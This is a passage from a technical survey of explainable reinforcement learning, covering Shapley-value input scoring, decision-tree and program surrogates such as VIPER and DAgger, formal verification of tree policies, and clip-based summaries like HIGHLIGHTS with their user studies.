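The 2025 paper works through an example in which road signs show a self-driving vehicle the direction and distance to its destination. At the first junction, the sign points right and gives 10 miles, and the vehicle turns right. At the second, the sign points left and gives 2 miles, and the vehicle turns left and arrives. Each turn loses 1 point and arriving earns 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would have led to a route of the same length.

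These are the results for the first junction, with conditional filling:

| What is explained | Sign hidden | Sign visible | Score for direction | Score for distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Return achieved | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimate of the return | 8.5 | 8 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The sign changes which route the vehicle takes but not its return, because both routes are equally long. It lowers the estimated return because it shows that the vehicle is at the first junction, where the return is 8, rather than the second, where it is 9. At the second junction, a vehicle that couldn't see the sign would turn the wrong way half the time and leave the map. Its average return would be 4 instead of 9, so direction and distance each get a score of 2.5 for their effect on the return.

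Distance gets as much credit as direction even if the vehicle only ever follows the arrow, since either one is enough to identify the junction. Beechey and colleagues also calculate the scores for a vehicle that ignores the distance and turns at random when it can't see the arrow. Direction then gets 0.5 and distance gets 0. The two calculations differ only in the assumption about what the vehicle does when part of the sign is hidden.

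Scoring inputs by their contribution to an agent's estimated return can be misleading. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, an agent that plays perfectly always draws. Its estimated return is 0 in every position, so all nine squares score 0, even when the agent must block a line to avoid losing. When Beechey and colleagues instead explained the return the agent achieved, the opponent's two marks in that line scored highest.

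Scoring inputs by their effect on an action can also mislead. In one small grid world, the agent's horizontal position contributed more than its vertical position to the probability of the best move. But the two contributed equally to the return, because knowing only the horizontal position also made the worst move more likely. In another grid, knowing only the vertical position made a wrong move more likely, so vertical position had a negative score.

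Beechey and colleagues also criticise studies that applied SHAP to the number that labels the chosen action. If 0 means left, 1 means stay and 2 means right, the average of left and right is "stay", which the agent may never do. Explaining the probability of each action avoids this problem.

People often want to rank inputs for the whole policy by averaging their scores over many states. Beechey and colleagues prove that under conditional filling, each input's scores for an action average exactly 0 over the states the agent visits, because the positive and negative scores cancel. The same happens with their scores for the estimated return. Chen and colleagues ranked their genes by average absolute score, which avoids the problem but doesn't show whether an input made an output larger or smaller.

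### Larger problems and benchmarks

In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) trained neural networks to predict the scores, so scoring a new state takes only one run of a network. They tested the method, FastSVERL, on the code-breaking game Mastermind. In a version with 8 inputs and 53 states, where they could calculate the exact values, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. They then trained it on versions with 24, 30 and 36 inputs. The number of training updates hardly changed, but they could not check the accuracy because they could not calculate the exact values.

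The largest version has a four-letter code made from A, B and C, and up to six guesses. The inputs are the letters of each guess and two clues, which give the number of letters in the right place and the number in the wrong place. Beechey and Şimşek show the scores for one position, in which the agent was about to guess CCCB:

| Guess | Right place | Wrong place |
|---|---|---|
| AACA | 1 | 0 |
| CCCC | 3 | 0 |
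| CBCC | 2 | 2 |
| BCCC | 2 | 2 |

The last three guesses had the most influence, and the first had almost none. Beechey and Şimşek call the first guess redundant because the others show that the code has one B and three Cs. But those three leave two possible codes, CCCB and CCBC, and only the clue to the first guess rules out CCBC. A careful human player would need that clue to choose the same next move as the agent.

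The low score may come from conditional filling. If the agent chooses its second guess in response to the first clue, then the second guess reveals what the clue was, and the method can assign the clue's importance to the later guesses. The approximation may also have been poor, or the agent may have ignored the clue and been lucky. We can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

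In a 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues explained at some length why a taxi's vertical position mattered more to an agent than its horizontal position. In 2025 they reported that they had accidentally swapped the two. Readers would have had little reason to doubt the original explanation, since it sounded sensible.

They recommend treating such explanations as hypotheses, and tested one for an agent playing Minesweeper, a game in which the player opens squares and must avoid hidden mines. Some unopened squares with mines had negative scores for the return. One possible reason was that seeing an unopened square made the agent more likely to open it. The squares' scores for that action were positive, as this hypothesis predicted. The test gives the explanation more support than plausibility alone, but it still relies on the same way of filling in hidden inputs.

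*XRL-Bench* (2024) provides a common test for comparing explanation methods on agents that take either tables of named quantities or images as input. It combines environments, methods that score the inputs, and measures of fidelity and stability. Fidelity here measures whether the highest-scoring inputs really affect the agent's action, which differs from the fidelity of a surrogate policy. Stability means that similar inputs get similar scores. The paper also introduces TabularSHAP and reports that it is competitive with the other methods. The same team designed the method and the test, so results from other groups would be more convincing.

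The dispute over hidden inputs also affects benchmarks of this kind. If a benchmark measures fidelity by removing the highest-ranked inputs, it has to replace them with something, which favors methods that use the same replacement. On the paddle agents, a test that used only realistic scenes would give a perfect score to a method that credited the wrong paddle.

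## Can a trained agent be copied into a policy that people can read?

A surrogate policy is a readable model that imitates the trained agent. It gives a rule for turning inputs into actions, whereas scores for pixels or named quantities show only which inputs affect an action. Surrogates were the most common kind of post-hoc method in the counts above.

### Fitting a tree to recorded games

In the simplest version, the agent plays some games while a program saves each state and the action the agent took. An algorithm then builds a decision tree from these pairs. The standard algorithm, CART, tries every input and threshold and splits the data using the combination that best separates the recorded actions. It repeats this within each branch until every group contains only one distinct action or the tree reaches a size limit.

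Agent A from the paddle example is awkward to copy in this way because each question in an ordinary tree compares one input with a fixed number, while agent A compares the ball's height with its paddle's height. Suppose the two heights vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1. A tree with the single question "is the ball above 0.5?" matches agent A in 75% of scenes. A tree that sorts the paddle's height into four bands, with a different ball threshold for each, has seven questions and matches agent A in about 94% of scenes. With 13 bands, the tree has 25 questions and matches it in 98%.

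An oblique tree can test weighted sums of inputs, so it needs only the question "is b − p above 0?". *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) copies neural networks into ordinary trees, oblique trees and linear formulas.

A more serious problem is that the ball and the opponent's paddle are always level in the recorded games. A rule that compares either one with the agent's own paddle therefore matches both agent A and agent B on every recorded state. Both inputs fit equally well, and CART's choice between them may depend on the order of the columns in the data. The ball's presence in the finished tree does not show that the agent relies on the ball.

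### Why small errors grow

A tree that closely matches the agent on recorded games may still play badly, because its mistakes take it to states that the agent never reached. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how these errors add up. Suppose a copy errs in a share ε of the states that the agent visits, and a game lasts T steps. If mistakes had no lasting effect, the copy would make about T·ε mistakes per game. But after one mistake it may be in a state unlike any in its training data and err again, so the expected number of mistakes can be as high as T²·ε.

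With an error rate of 1% and games of 100 steps, a copy that always recovers at once makes one mistake per game on average, while a copy that errs at every step after its first mistake makes about 37.

Ross and colleagues saw the effect in the racing game Super Tux Kart, where a person drove laps and a linear model learned from them to steer using the screen image. Training on more laps didn't improve the model, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros, a model trained to copy a planning program often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before reaching them, so the data had no examples of getting free.

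Their solution, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects data from the copy's own games:

1. The expert plays, and the researchers fit a copy to its recorded states and actions.
2. The copy plays, and the researchers record the states it reaches.
3. They find out which action the expert would take in each of those states, and add the answers to the data.
4. They fit a new copy to all the data so far and return to step 2.

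After a set number of rounds, they keep the copy that did best in validation. In the racing game, each round added about one lap of data, and after 15 rounds the copy no longer fell off the track.

The expert can be a person, a planning program or a trained agent. If it is a trained agent, step 3 only requires querying it, but step 2 requires an environment where a bad copy can act without doing harm.

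Ross and colleagues prove that DAgger can find a copy that loses at most about u·T·ε more reward than the expert. Here ε is the lowest error rate that a copy of the chosen type could achieve on all the states visited during training, and u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the errors don't compound. If one wrong action can forfeit the rest of the game, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

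DAgger doesn't resolve the ambiguity in the paddle example. The opponent's paddle stays level with the ball whichever copy plays, so the new states still can't be used to tell the two rules apart.

### Fidelity and reward

Researchers usually report two numbers for a copy. Its reward is what it earns when it plays by itself. Its fidelity is the share of states in which it picks the same action as the agent:

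fidelity = states with the same action / states tested

A copy can match the agent's actions on most steps and still play badly. Suppose an agent wins every point in Pong, in rallies of 50 steps each. In 49 of those steps any move is harmless, because the paddle has time to correct it. In the remaining step the paddle must move up or it will miss the ball. A copy that gets only that step wrong matches the agent on 98% of steps but loses every point.

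| | Steps that match the agent | Fidelity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy that errs only in the decisive step | 49 of 50 | 98% | Loses 0–21 |
| Copy that errs in 20 harmless steps | 30 of 50 | 60% | Wins 21–0 |

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, prove that a copy can match an agent in nearly every state and still earn far less reward. In their example, the agent walks left along a corridor to a turning that leads to a large reward. A copy that always goes left matches the agent everywhere except at the turning, and earns nothing. A copy that always goes right matches it in only one state, but reaches a slightly smaller reward at the other end.

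Fidelity is also of little use for understanding an agent that hardly varies its actions. *ReShap* (2026), which reports the fidelity of three kinds of copy, omits one result each for the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner because the recorded games contained fewer than two distinct actions. A copy that always took that one action would have perfect fidelity on those recordings, whatever the agent's reasons for choosing it.

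A high reward doesn't show that a copy is faithful. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), a decision tree outperformed the agent it was meant to explain. The higher reward is useful to anyone who wants to use the tree, but it also means that the tree and the agent act differently in states that affect the reward.

### VIPER

DAgger treats all mismatches alike, so it spends much of a tree's size on states in which the choice hardly matters. Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER to concentrate on the costly ones. It uses the agent's Q-values to give each state a weight:

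w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the value of the state, and the minimum is the Q-value of the worst available action. Each round of VIPER then has four steps:

1. The newest tree plays several games. In the first round, the agent plays them itself.
2. The program records the agent's choice of action in every state from these games and adds the results to the data.
3. It draws a new sample from all the data, in which a state with twice the weight is twice as likely to appear.
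4. It fits a tree to this sample with CART.

In the rally above, suppose the best action has a Q-value of 1 at every step, and the worst action has a Q-value of 0.99 at the harmless steps and −1 at the decisive one. Each harmless step then gets a weight of 0.01, and the decisive step gets a weight of 2. The decisive step makes up 2% of the recorded states but about 80% of the new sample, so a tree that gets it wrong will fit the sample badly.

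Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on a DQN agent that won every point in Atari Pong. They ran 80 rounds of 10 games each. The resulting tree also won every point, and DAgger needed a tree about ten times as large to do the same:

| Average score in Pong | Nodes in the VIPER tree | Nodes in the DAgger tree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

A tree with 769 nodes, counting both questions and final actions, is still hard to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can always look up the rules behind one of VIPER's decisions, but that its large trees aren't simulatable in Lipton's sense. VIPER was designed to produce trees that a computer could check, which is a different goal from making them easy for people to read.

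The Pong result is also weak evidence about why the DQN agent played as it did. The agent received images, while the tree received only the position and velocity of the ball and measurements of the agent's own paddle, not the opponent's. If the agent had learned to follow the opponent's paddle, as Delfosse and colleagues showed is possible, the tree could only have represented this as following the ball.

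VIPER's weights are less meaningful for agents that output action probabilities instead of Q-values. For these agents, VIPER replaces each Q-value with the logarithm of the action's probability, so a state gets a high weight if the agent is very unlikely to take some action there. This weight measures the agent's confidence, which may not match how much the choice of action affects the score. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) also weights imitation by how much better one action is than another, for cases where several actions look equally good but one leads to a clearly higher return.

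### State machines for agents with memory

A tree that receives only the current state can't reproduce an agent with a memory layer, like the Atari agents that Greydanus and colleagues studied. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) turn such agents into finite-state machines in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*. Each machine has a fixed set of states, one action for each state, and a table that gives the next state for every type of observation.

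They train two small networks that compress the agent's memory and its processed view of the screen into codes made of −1, 0 and 1. They insert these networks into the agent so that everything it remembers or sees passes through the codes. If the agent then plays worse, they train the combined network to match the original agent's action probabilities. Finally, they list the codes that occur during play and merge those that have the same effect.

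In Pong, this reduced 373 memory states and 372 types of observation to three states and ten types, and the machine still won 21–0. Its next state depended only on the current observation, so it made no use of memory. Because the agent also saw only one frame at a time, it must have won without knowing which way the ball was moving. This was probably possible because the researchers used a version of the game without random variation. In Bowling, the machine did not use the screen and repeated a fixed sequence of actions, which isn't obvious to someone who watches the agent play. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, it always moved the chicken up.

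The machine for Breakout did much worse than the agent, with a best score of 423 against 773. The player must press the fire button to continue after clearing the first wall of bricks, and the machine didn't press it. The compression had lost the agent's response to this situation, which was rare in the data.

Merging states can also make a machine harder to understand. Danesh, Koul and colleagues found in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) that merging may combine states with different meanings. Their method starts from the unmerged machine and makes only reductions that keep the policy's key decision points.

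### Graphs of a whole policy

A decision tree shows which action the agent takes now, but not where that action leads. To show where actions lead, *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) summarises a policy as a graph. Each node is a group of states that the agent treats alike, and each arrow gives the probability of moving from one group to another.

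Their program first groups recorded states by the agent's action. It then looks for yes-or-no features that affect the value V within a group. The importance of a feature is

I = (V₀ − V₁) · √(p₀ · p₁)

where V₀ and V₁ are the average values of states without and with the feature, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of such states in the group. If the averages are −6 and −2 and each kind makes up half the group, the importance is −4 · 0.5 = −2. The program splits the group with the largest importance, ignoring the sign, and repeats this until no importance exceeds a threshold.

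Topin and Veloso tested the method on an invented production task, in which an agent makes an item from parts that may themselves need other parts. The largest version had about a billion states, but the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items. Given 10% of the states of a smaller version, the program correctly classified features as important or unimportant more than 93% of the time. However, Topin and Veloso calculated the policies exactly instead of training a neural network, and the features were already clean yes-or-no facts.

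The method also assumes that states with similar values have similar futures. This assumption would fail in the noughts and crosses example above, where every position is worth 0. The program would find no important features and stop after grouping the positions by the next move.

### Programs

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) introduced PIRL, the program search described earlier, in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*. An engineer first writes a sketch that fixes the program's general form but leaves out its numbers and conditions. For a simulated racing car, the sketch allowed programs that switch between PID controllers, standard formulas that correct an error using its present size, recent total and rate of change.

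The search then fills in the sketch so that the program's actions are as close as possible to the network's. It repeatedly adds states that the program itself reaches to the set on which the two are compared. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) describes this search as imitation learning through DAgger. Without the added states, a 12-hour search found no program that could complete the race.

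One finished program controls the accelerator using only two of the 29 sensors. It sets a target engine speed, which is slightly higher when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track. On the easier of two tracks, the program's lap took 61.6 seconds and the network's took 54.3. On the harder track, the program took 2 minutes 39 seconds and the network took 1 minute 50 seconds. The program also finished on all four tracks that were not used to train either of them, while the network crashed on each one.

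The engineers' knowledge probably explains part of this success, since the sketch restricted the search to controllers that are known to drive smoothly, while the network had to learn smooth driving from its reward. Small differences in lap time also mean little. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a later study with the same simulator, notes that its results vary even when the random seed stays the same, and reports results over 25 seeds.

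### Copying agents that see images

Decision trees and short programs suit named inputs, such as a ball's position, better than raw pixels. A tree fitted to the pixels of a game screen would also need different tests for every place where the ball could be. Researchers therefore convert the screen into a list of objects before fitting the tree or program.

Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, do this with a simple program. It treats the most common colour as background and joins neighbouring pixels of the same colour into objects. It then records each object's position, and its velocity from one frame to the next. They fitted decision trees to games played by Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. These are the results for five of their 13 games:

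| Game | Fidelity | Fidelity when the game sometimes repeats the last action |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 98.0% | 88.7% |
| Seaquest | 93.2% | 66.2% |
| Pong | 90.3% | 82.4% |
| Space Invaders | 78.9% | 78.0% |
| Boxing | 74.1% | 77.6% |

Boxing was difficult because the boxers' moving arms keep producing new shapes, and the program treats each shape as a new object. Even in simple games it separates objects oddly. In Breakout, the ball and paddle are the same colour, so when they touch, the program treats them as a third object.

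Sieusahai and Guzdial don't report how well the trees play, so the 98% for Ms. Pac-Man doesn't show whether the tree avoids the ghosts when it matters. To check whether the agent relied on the same objects as the tree, they altered the objects that mattered most to the tree, choosing the changes that most affected its prediction, and showed the agent the altered state. The agent changed its action in 72% of cases on average, ranging from 41% in Asterix to 95% in Ms. Pac-Man.

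This is better evidence than fidelity alone, because nobody had used the agent's responses to choose the changes. But the test did not compare these with changes to objects that the copy ignored, and an agent might change its action after almost any strange alteration. The test also used a copy made of 100 trees, not the single tree that a person would read.

### Recent copies

Recent results show that some agents are much easier to copy than others. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) fitted trees to ten trained networks, with a maximum tree size of 1,024. The table shows the average reward on five of the tasks:

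| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) | 500 | 488 |
| Landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) | 149 | 233 |
| Swimming robot (Swimmer) | 355 | 355 |
| Running robot with two legs (HalfCheetah) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walking robot (Walker2d) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees lost 44% of the reward on HalfCheetah and 54% on Walker2d. The size limit may explain part of the loss, since copying a stronger agent may take a larger tree. In 2018, VIPER's tree for a similar running robot earned 96% of its network's reward, but it had 9,757 nodes and copied a network less than half as good as the 2026 one.

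Trees also grow quickly when several agents work together. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fitted a tree to each agent. Each tree had about 1,800 questions in total when limited to 15 per decision, and about 4,200 when limited to 20. The distance to the nearest target appeared in 18% of the questions, more than any other input. Counts like this give a rough idea of what the trees depend on, but the trees are too large for anyone to read in full.

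In the past, few researchers tested whether people could read the copies. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticised earlier work on tree policies for claiming readability without testing it on people. The 2025 SILVER study gave participants Ms. Pac-Man states and a decision tree and asked them to work out the tree's action. This task measures whether people can follow the tree, but not whether the tree helps them predict the original agent.

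Participants in *ReShap* answered similar questions, with inputs such as "Feature 2 = 6909.615". A participant could follow the branches to the right answer without knowing what Feature 2 is. Lipton would call such a tree simulatable but not decomposable.

### Using the copy in place of the agent

Once the copy replaces the network, it should be judged by the reward it earns rather than by how closely it imitates the network. People can also correct the copy by hand, and it may be simple enough for a computer to prove how it will behave. Such a proof applies only to the copy, so it protects users only if the copy makes the decisions.

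Bastani and colleagues applied VIPER to a simplified Pong, in which the player keeps a ball from falling past a paddle at the bottom of the screen. The resulting decision tree had 31 nodes and played perfectly in 50 test games. To prove that it never loses, they only needed to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within a fixed number of steps, because the same argument then applies again.

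A decision tree takes one fixed action in each region of the state space, and the ball moves in straight lines between bounces, so the whole game can be written as linear equations and inequalities. A program called Z3 searched these for a case where the paddle misses the ball. It found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it.

The original network did not make this mistake, so someone who used the tree to explain the network would have reported a fault that the network didn't have. Someone who planned to use the tree itself could fix the problem. Bastani and colleagues did so either by adding a question at the top of the tree that led to a safer action or by making the paddle slightly longer. With either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. The researchers had no way of knowing whether the network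 had other faults.

Checking how far the inputs could change before the action changed was also faster for trees than for networks. In Atari Pong, this took under three seconds per state for the VIPER tree. For a neural network on the same task, a verification tool took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the five states and timed out on the fifth after an hour.

A proof establishes only a specific property under specific conditions. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, Bastani and colleagues proved that a three-node tree keeps the pole up, but only for the first ten steps and for a linear approximation of the physics. In another version of the task, the tree and the network both earned the maximum reward, but neither was stable, meaning neither reliably brought the system to rest at its target. The researchers had to copy a conventional controller designed for stability to get a tree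 they could verify.

If the original agent sees images, the program that finds the objects is deployed with the tree. The robustness results for Pong start from the positions of the ball and the paddle, so they don't cover that program's errors in locating the ball. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, recent work on readable agents relies on neural networks to find the objects. People can then read the rules that choose the action, but the network that locates the ball remains a black box.

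## What do example scenes and written accounts tell people about an agent?

A decision tree with thousands of questions is too large to give people an overview of what an agent does. Watching a film of the agent playing is easier, and it shows the agent itself rather than a model that imitates it. But an agent can play thousands of games, and little of interest happens in most of them. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) therefore proposes cutting long recordings down to a short film of key moments, as sports scouts do.

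### Choosing clips from recorded games

Their program, also called HIGHLIGHTS, runs the agent through simulated games and gives every state an importance score:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The score is the gap between the Q-values of the best and the worst action. If Pac-Man is in an open corridor with no ghosts nearby, the four directions might have Q-values of 50, 49, 48 and 47. The gap is 3, so it hardly matters where he goes. If a ghost is right beside him, the values might be 60, 55, 50 and −20. The gap is then 80, so the program chooses this scene over the first. VIPER, the tree-fitting method described above, weights states by the same gap if the agent always takes its best action.

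In the Pac-Man experiments, HIGHLIGHTS picked five clips of 40 steps each from 50 games. Each clip shows the steps leading up to an important state and the ten steps after it. When HIGHLIGHTS finds a more important state, it drops the least important clip, so the five clips can end up nearly alike, for example five narrow escapes from a ghost. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and can replace only that one. Less dramatic scenes of a different kind can therefore stay.

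Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three Pac-Man agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, which averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. These agents calculated Q-values as a weighted sum of seven features, without a neural network. Participants watched summaries of two agents with the score hidden, chose one to play on their behalf, and earned ten cents if they chose the better one.

In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with randomly chosen clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of the agent's play. If people were right 60% of the time with random clips, for example, a ratio of 2.4 would mean 78% with HIGHLIGHTS. The opening clips misled people because the best agent took more risks early on, so some participants expected it to lose soon. In the second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV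 improved on HIGHLIGHTS in the hardest comparison, between the two weaker agents. Many participants pointed to a clip in which a ghost caught the weakest agent.

That reaction also shows a weakness of clips, which don't show how often something happens. An agent that gets caught in one game out of 50 could look as careless as one that gets caught every time. People's confidence was also a poor guide to how well they chose. In the second experiment, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it leaves out.

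The score also depends on the agent's own Q-values. An agent that never learned that ghosts are dangerous may have similar Q-values for every direction when a ghost is beside it. The program would then leave out the scenes that reveal this fault.

Even with accurate Q-values, the score favours states where a single move makes a large difference. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that in Pac-Man it picks out states right next to food or close to a ghost. Such states show a plan succeeding or failing. The method in that paper instead looks for the positions the agent is trying to reach, which may be different.

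To help someone choose between two agents, *I Don't Think So* (2021) builds a summary from clips of states where the agents would act differently. The method would produce no clips from the paddle agents' training games, because the agents act the same way in them.

### Critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, had people in mind who must supervise a robot or a self-driving car. They show the user the states in which the policy strongly prefers a few actions to all the others. One way to find these states is to measure the entropy of the action probabilities, which is high when the agent acts almost at random:

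H = −Σ p · ln p

A state is critical if the entropy of the agent's action probabilities is below a chosen threshold. If the agent gives each of four actions a probability of 25%, the entropy is 1.39. If it gives one action 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17.

The entropy identifies critical states only if the agent acts randomly when its choice doesn't matter. Ordinary training may produce an agent that always picks one action, which would make every state look critical. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their agents to maximise randomness as well as reward. They still got more reliable results from a second definition, based on the best Q-value minus the average Q-value. They explain that an agent may learn to exploit quirks of its environment to make its actions look more random than they are.

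Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, use a third score, the gap between the best and the second-best Q-value. They needed it because the Atari version of Pac-Man has nine joystick actions, some of which overlap, such as "left" and "up-left". Their agents rarely chose certain actions, so the Q-values of these actions may have been arbitrarily low. The choice of score changes which scenes people see, as three invented Pac-Man states illustrate:

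| State | Q-values | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open corridor | 50, 49, 48, 47 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Ghost on one side | 60, 55, 50, −20 | 80 | 23.75 | 5 |
| Ghosts on three sides | 40, −20, −20, −20 | 60 | 45 | 60 |

The original HIGHLIGHTS score ranks the single ghost above the three ghosts, although Pac-Man has three safe ways to escape the single ghost. The other two scores reverse the order. But the gap to the second-best action can also miss states where the choice matters. With Q-values of 40, 40, −20 and −20, the gap is 0, even though half the available moves are bad.

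Huang and colleagues want users to compare the policy's critical states with the states they consider critical themselves. Suppose a car's policy treats red lights, pedestrians on a crosswalk and empty crosswalks as critical reasons to stop. One person may refuse to ride in it because they think stopping at an empty crosswalk is wrong. Another may accept the car but watch for pedestrians who cross elsewhere, since the critical states don't include them.

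The researchers tested how people react to such errors in a study of Pong with 72 participants. They drew up the sets of critical states by hand instead of taking them from a trained agent. Some participants saw a correct set, others saw a set with a missing state, an unnecessary state or a wrong move, and a control group learned only that the policy won 95% of its games. Only seeing a wrong move significantly lowered people's trust in the policy, even though a missing state could mean, in a car, that the policy doesn't recognise a danger. Almost half of those who saw the correct set would still have taken control at critical moments that the policy could handle.

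Each group had about 12 people, so the study could detect only large effects. Huang and colleagues also ran a study with trained policies, and they conclude from their studies that people judge how far to trust a robot better when they see its critical states than when they just watch it act. But the Pong results suggest that people notice a mistake in a clip much more easily than they notice that a clip is missing.

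### Several reasons to show a scene

Sequeira and Gervasio's Frogger method chooses clips by several criteria, called interestingness elements. Besides the visit counts and outcome probabilities explained above, it looks for situations where the agent's estimated value is especially high or low. Visit counts don't depend on whether the agent has learned good Q-values, so they can reveal a region that a weak agent rarely reaches, such as the far side of the river.

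In Sequeira and Gervasio's user study, people watched clips of agents' behaviour and judged what each agent could and couldn't do. According to Huber and colleagues' summary, the clips helped people identify where an agent spent its time and where it needed more training. Sequeira and Gervasio concluded that using a variety of criteria to choose the clips was crucial. A viewer who sees only an agent's best moments would learn little about where it fails.

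### Do saliency maps make the clips more useful?

A clip shows what the agent does but not which parts of the screen affect its choices. Huber and colleagues tested whether saliency maps could add this information. They trained three DQN agents to play Atari Pac-Man with different rewards. The first earned the normal points. The second earned rewards only for eating power pills, which make the ghosts edible for a while. The third received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it.

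They divided 133 people among four conditions. Participants saw clips chosen either at random or by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with or without saliency maps in green on top of the game. The maps came from LRP-argmax, the relevance method mentioned earlier. Each summary showed five states, with the ten steps before and after each.

In the first task, participants described each agent's strategy and chose up to three objects that mattered most to it. They gained points for correct objects and lost points for wrong ones. In the second, they compared two agents at a time and chose the one they would want to play for them.

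| | Random clips | Random clips with maps | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for choosing objects | 1.5 | 0.73 | 2.5 | 2.55 |
| Better agent chosen | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |

The choice of clips made the clearest difference. Selecting them with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV significantly improved the object scores, with and without maps. It also significantly improved the choice between agents when there were no maps.

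Adding maps did not significantly improve results on either task, though two differences came close to significance. With random clips, people made the correct choice 65% of the time with maps and 54% without. With HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, written descriptions scored 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without. People who saw the maps were more likely to write that the agent responded to the area around Pac-Man, while those who saw the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were better at identifying the agent's goal.

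Few participants said they relied on the maps. In pilot tests, some people thought an agent was good if its map highlighted many areas, because the agent seemed to consider more information. Huber and colleagues say such maps occur because the agent has not yet learned what matters. They also found that their maps hardly distinguish between actions, so a map does little to explain why an agent went left rather than right.

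We should be cautious about the description scores. Two of the researchers who had trained the agents wrote the expected answers in advance, and these answers treated the area around Pac-Man as the agents' source of information. Participants therefore gained points for repeating what the maps highlighted, whether or not the maps showed what the network actually used. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that there is not yet a way to find an agent's true reasons for its choices and check such answers against them.

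### Inventing scenes that change the action

All these summaries use games that the agent played, so clips from training can't distinguish the paddle agents. The two agents do act differently when the ball is at 0.8, the opponent's paddle is at 0.2 and the agent's own paddle is at 0.5. Agent A's score is then 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so it moves up, while Agent B's score is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so it moves down.

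Like the counterfactual explanations for mobile networks described above, a counterfactual scene shows the smallest change that would alter the agent's action. It can explain, for example, why the agent went up and not down. When a scene consists of only three numbers, we can calculate the closest counterfactual. Suppose the ball and the opponent's paddle are at 0.8, the agent's own paddle is at 0.5, and we measure closeness as straight-line distance. For agent A, the smallest change that reaches the tipping point is to lower the ball and raise the agent's own paddle until both are at 0.65. For agent B, it is to lower the opponent's paddle and raise the agent's own until both are at 0.65. These changes correctly show that agent A follows the ball and agent B follows the opponent's paddle.

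For an agent that plays from the screen, the smallest change to the pixels that would alter its action tends to be faint noise that people can't see or interpret. Researchers therefore use generative models, which learn to draw realistic pictures. Olson and colleagues developed such a method for Atari agents in 2021. Their network learns to redraw a screen from the agent's action probabilities and a code that describes the scene without revealing the agent's action. To produce a counterfactual, the method looks for the smallest change to the agent's internal representation of the screen that would make it prefer another action, then redraws the scene with the new probabilities. In their user study, the pictures helped people without machine learning expertise identify a flawed agent.

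Huber, Olson and colleagues proposed a simpler method in 2023. It sorts recorded screens by the action the agent took, then trains a network to alter a screen from one group so that it could belong to another, much as other networks turn photographs into paintings. The method needs no access to the agent's weights. In their user study, it was better than the earlier method at helping people identify different agents' strategies.

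A serious limitation of the simpler method is that its pictures show what usually accompanies an action, which may include things the agent ignores. With the paddle agents, the network would learn the same thing from A's records as from B's, and would lower the ball and the opponent's paddle together.

Requiring a counterfactual to look realistic can hide the same difference. If we repeat the calculation for the paddle agents but keep the ball and the opponent's paddle at the same height, the closest tipping point for both agents has all three objects at 0.7. Only an unrealistic scene can distinguish A from B, although a realistic one is easier to understand and the agent may encounter it.

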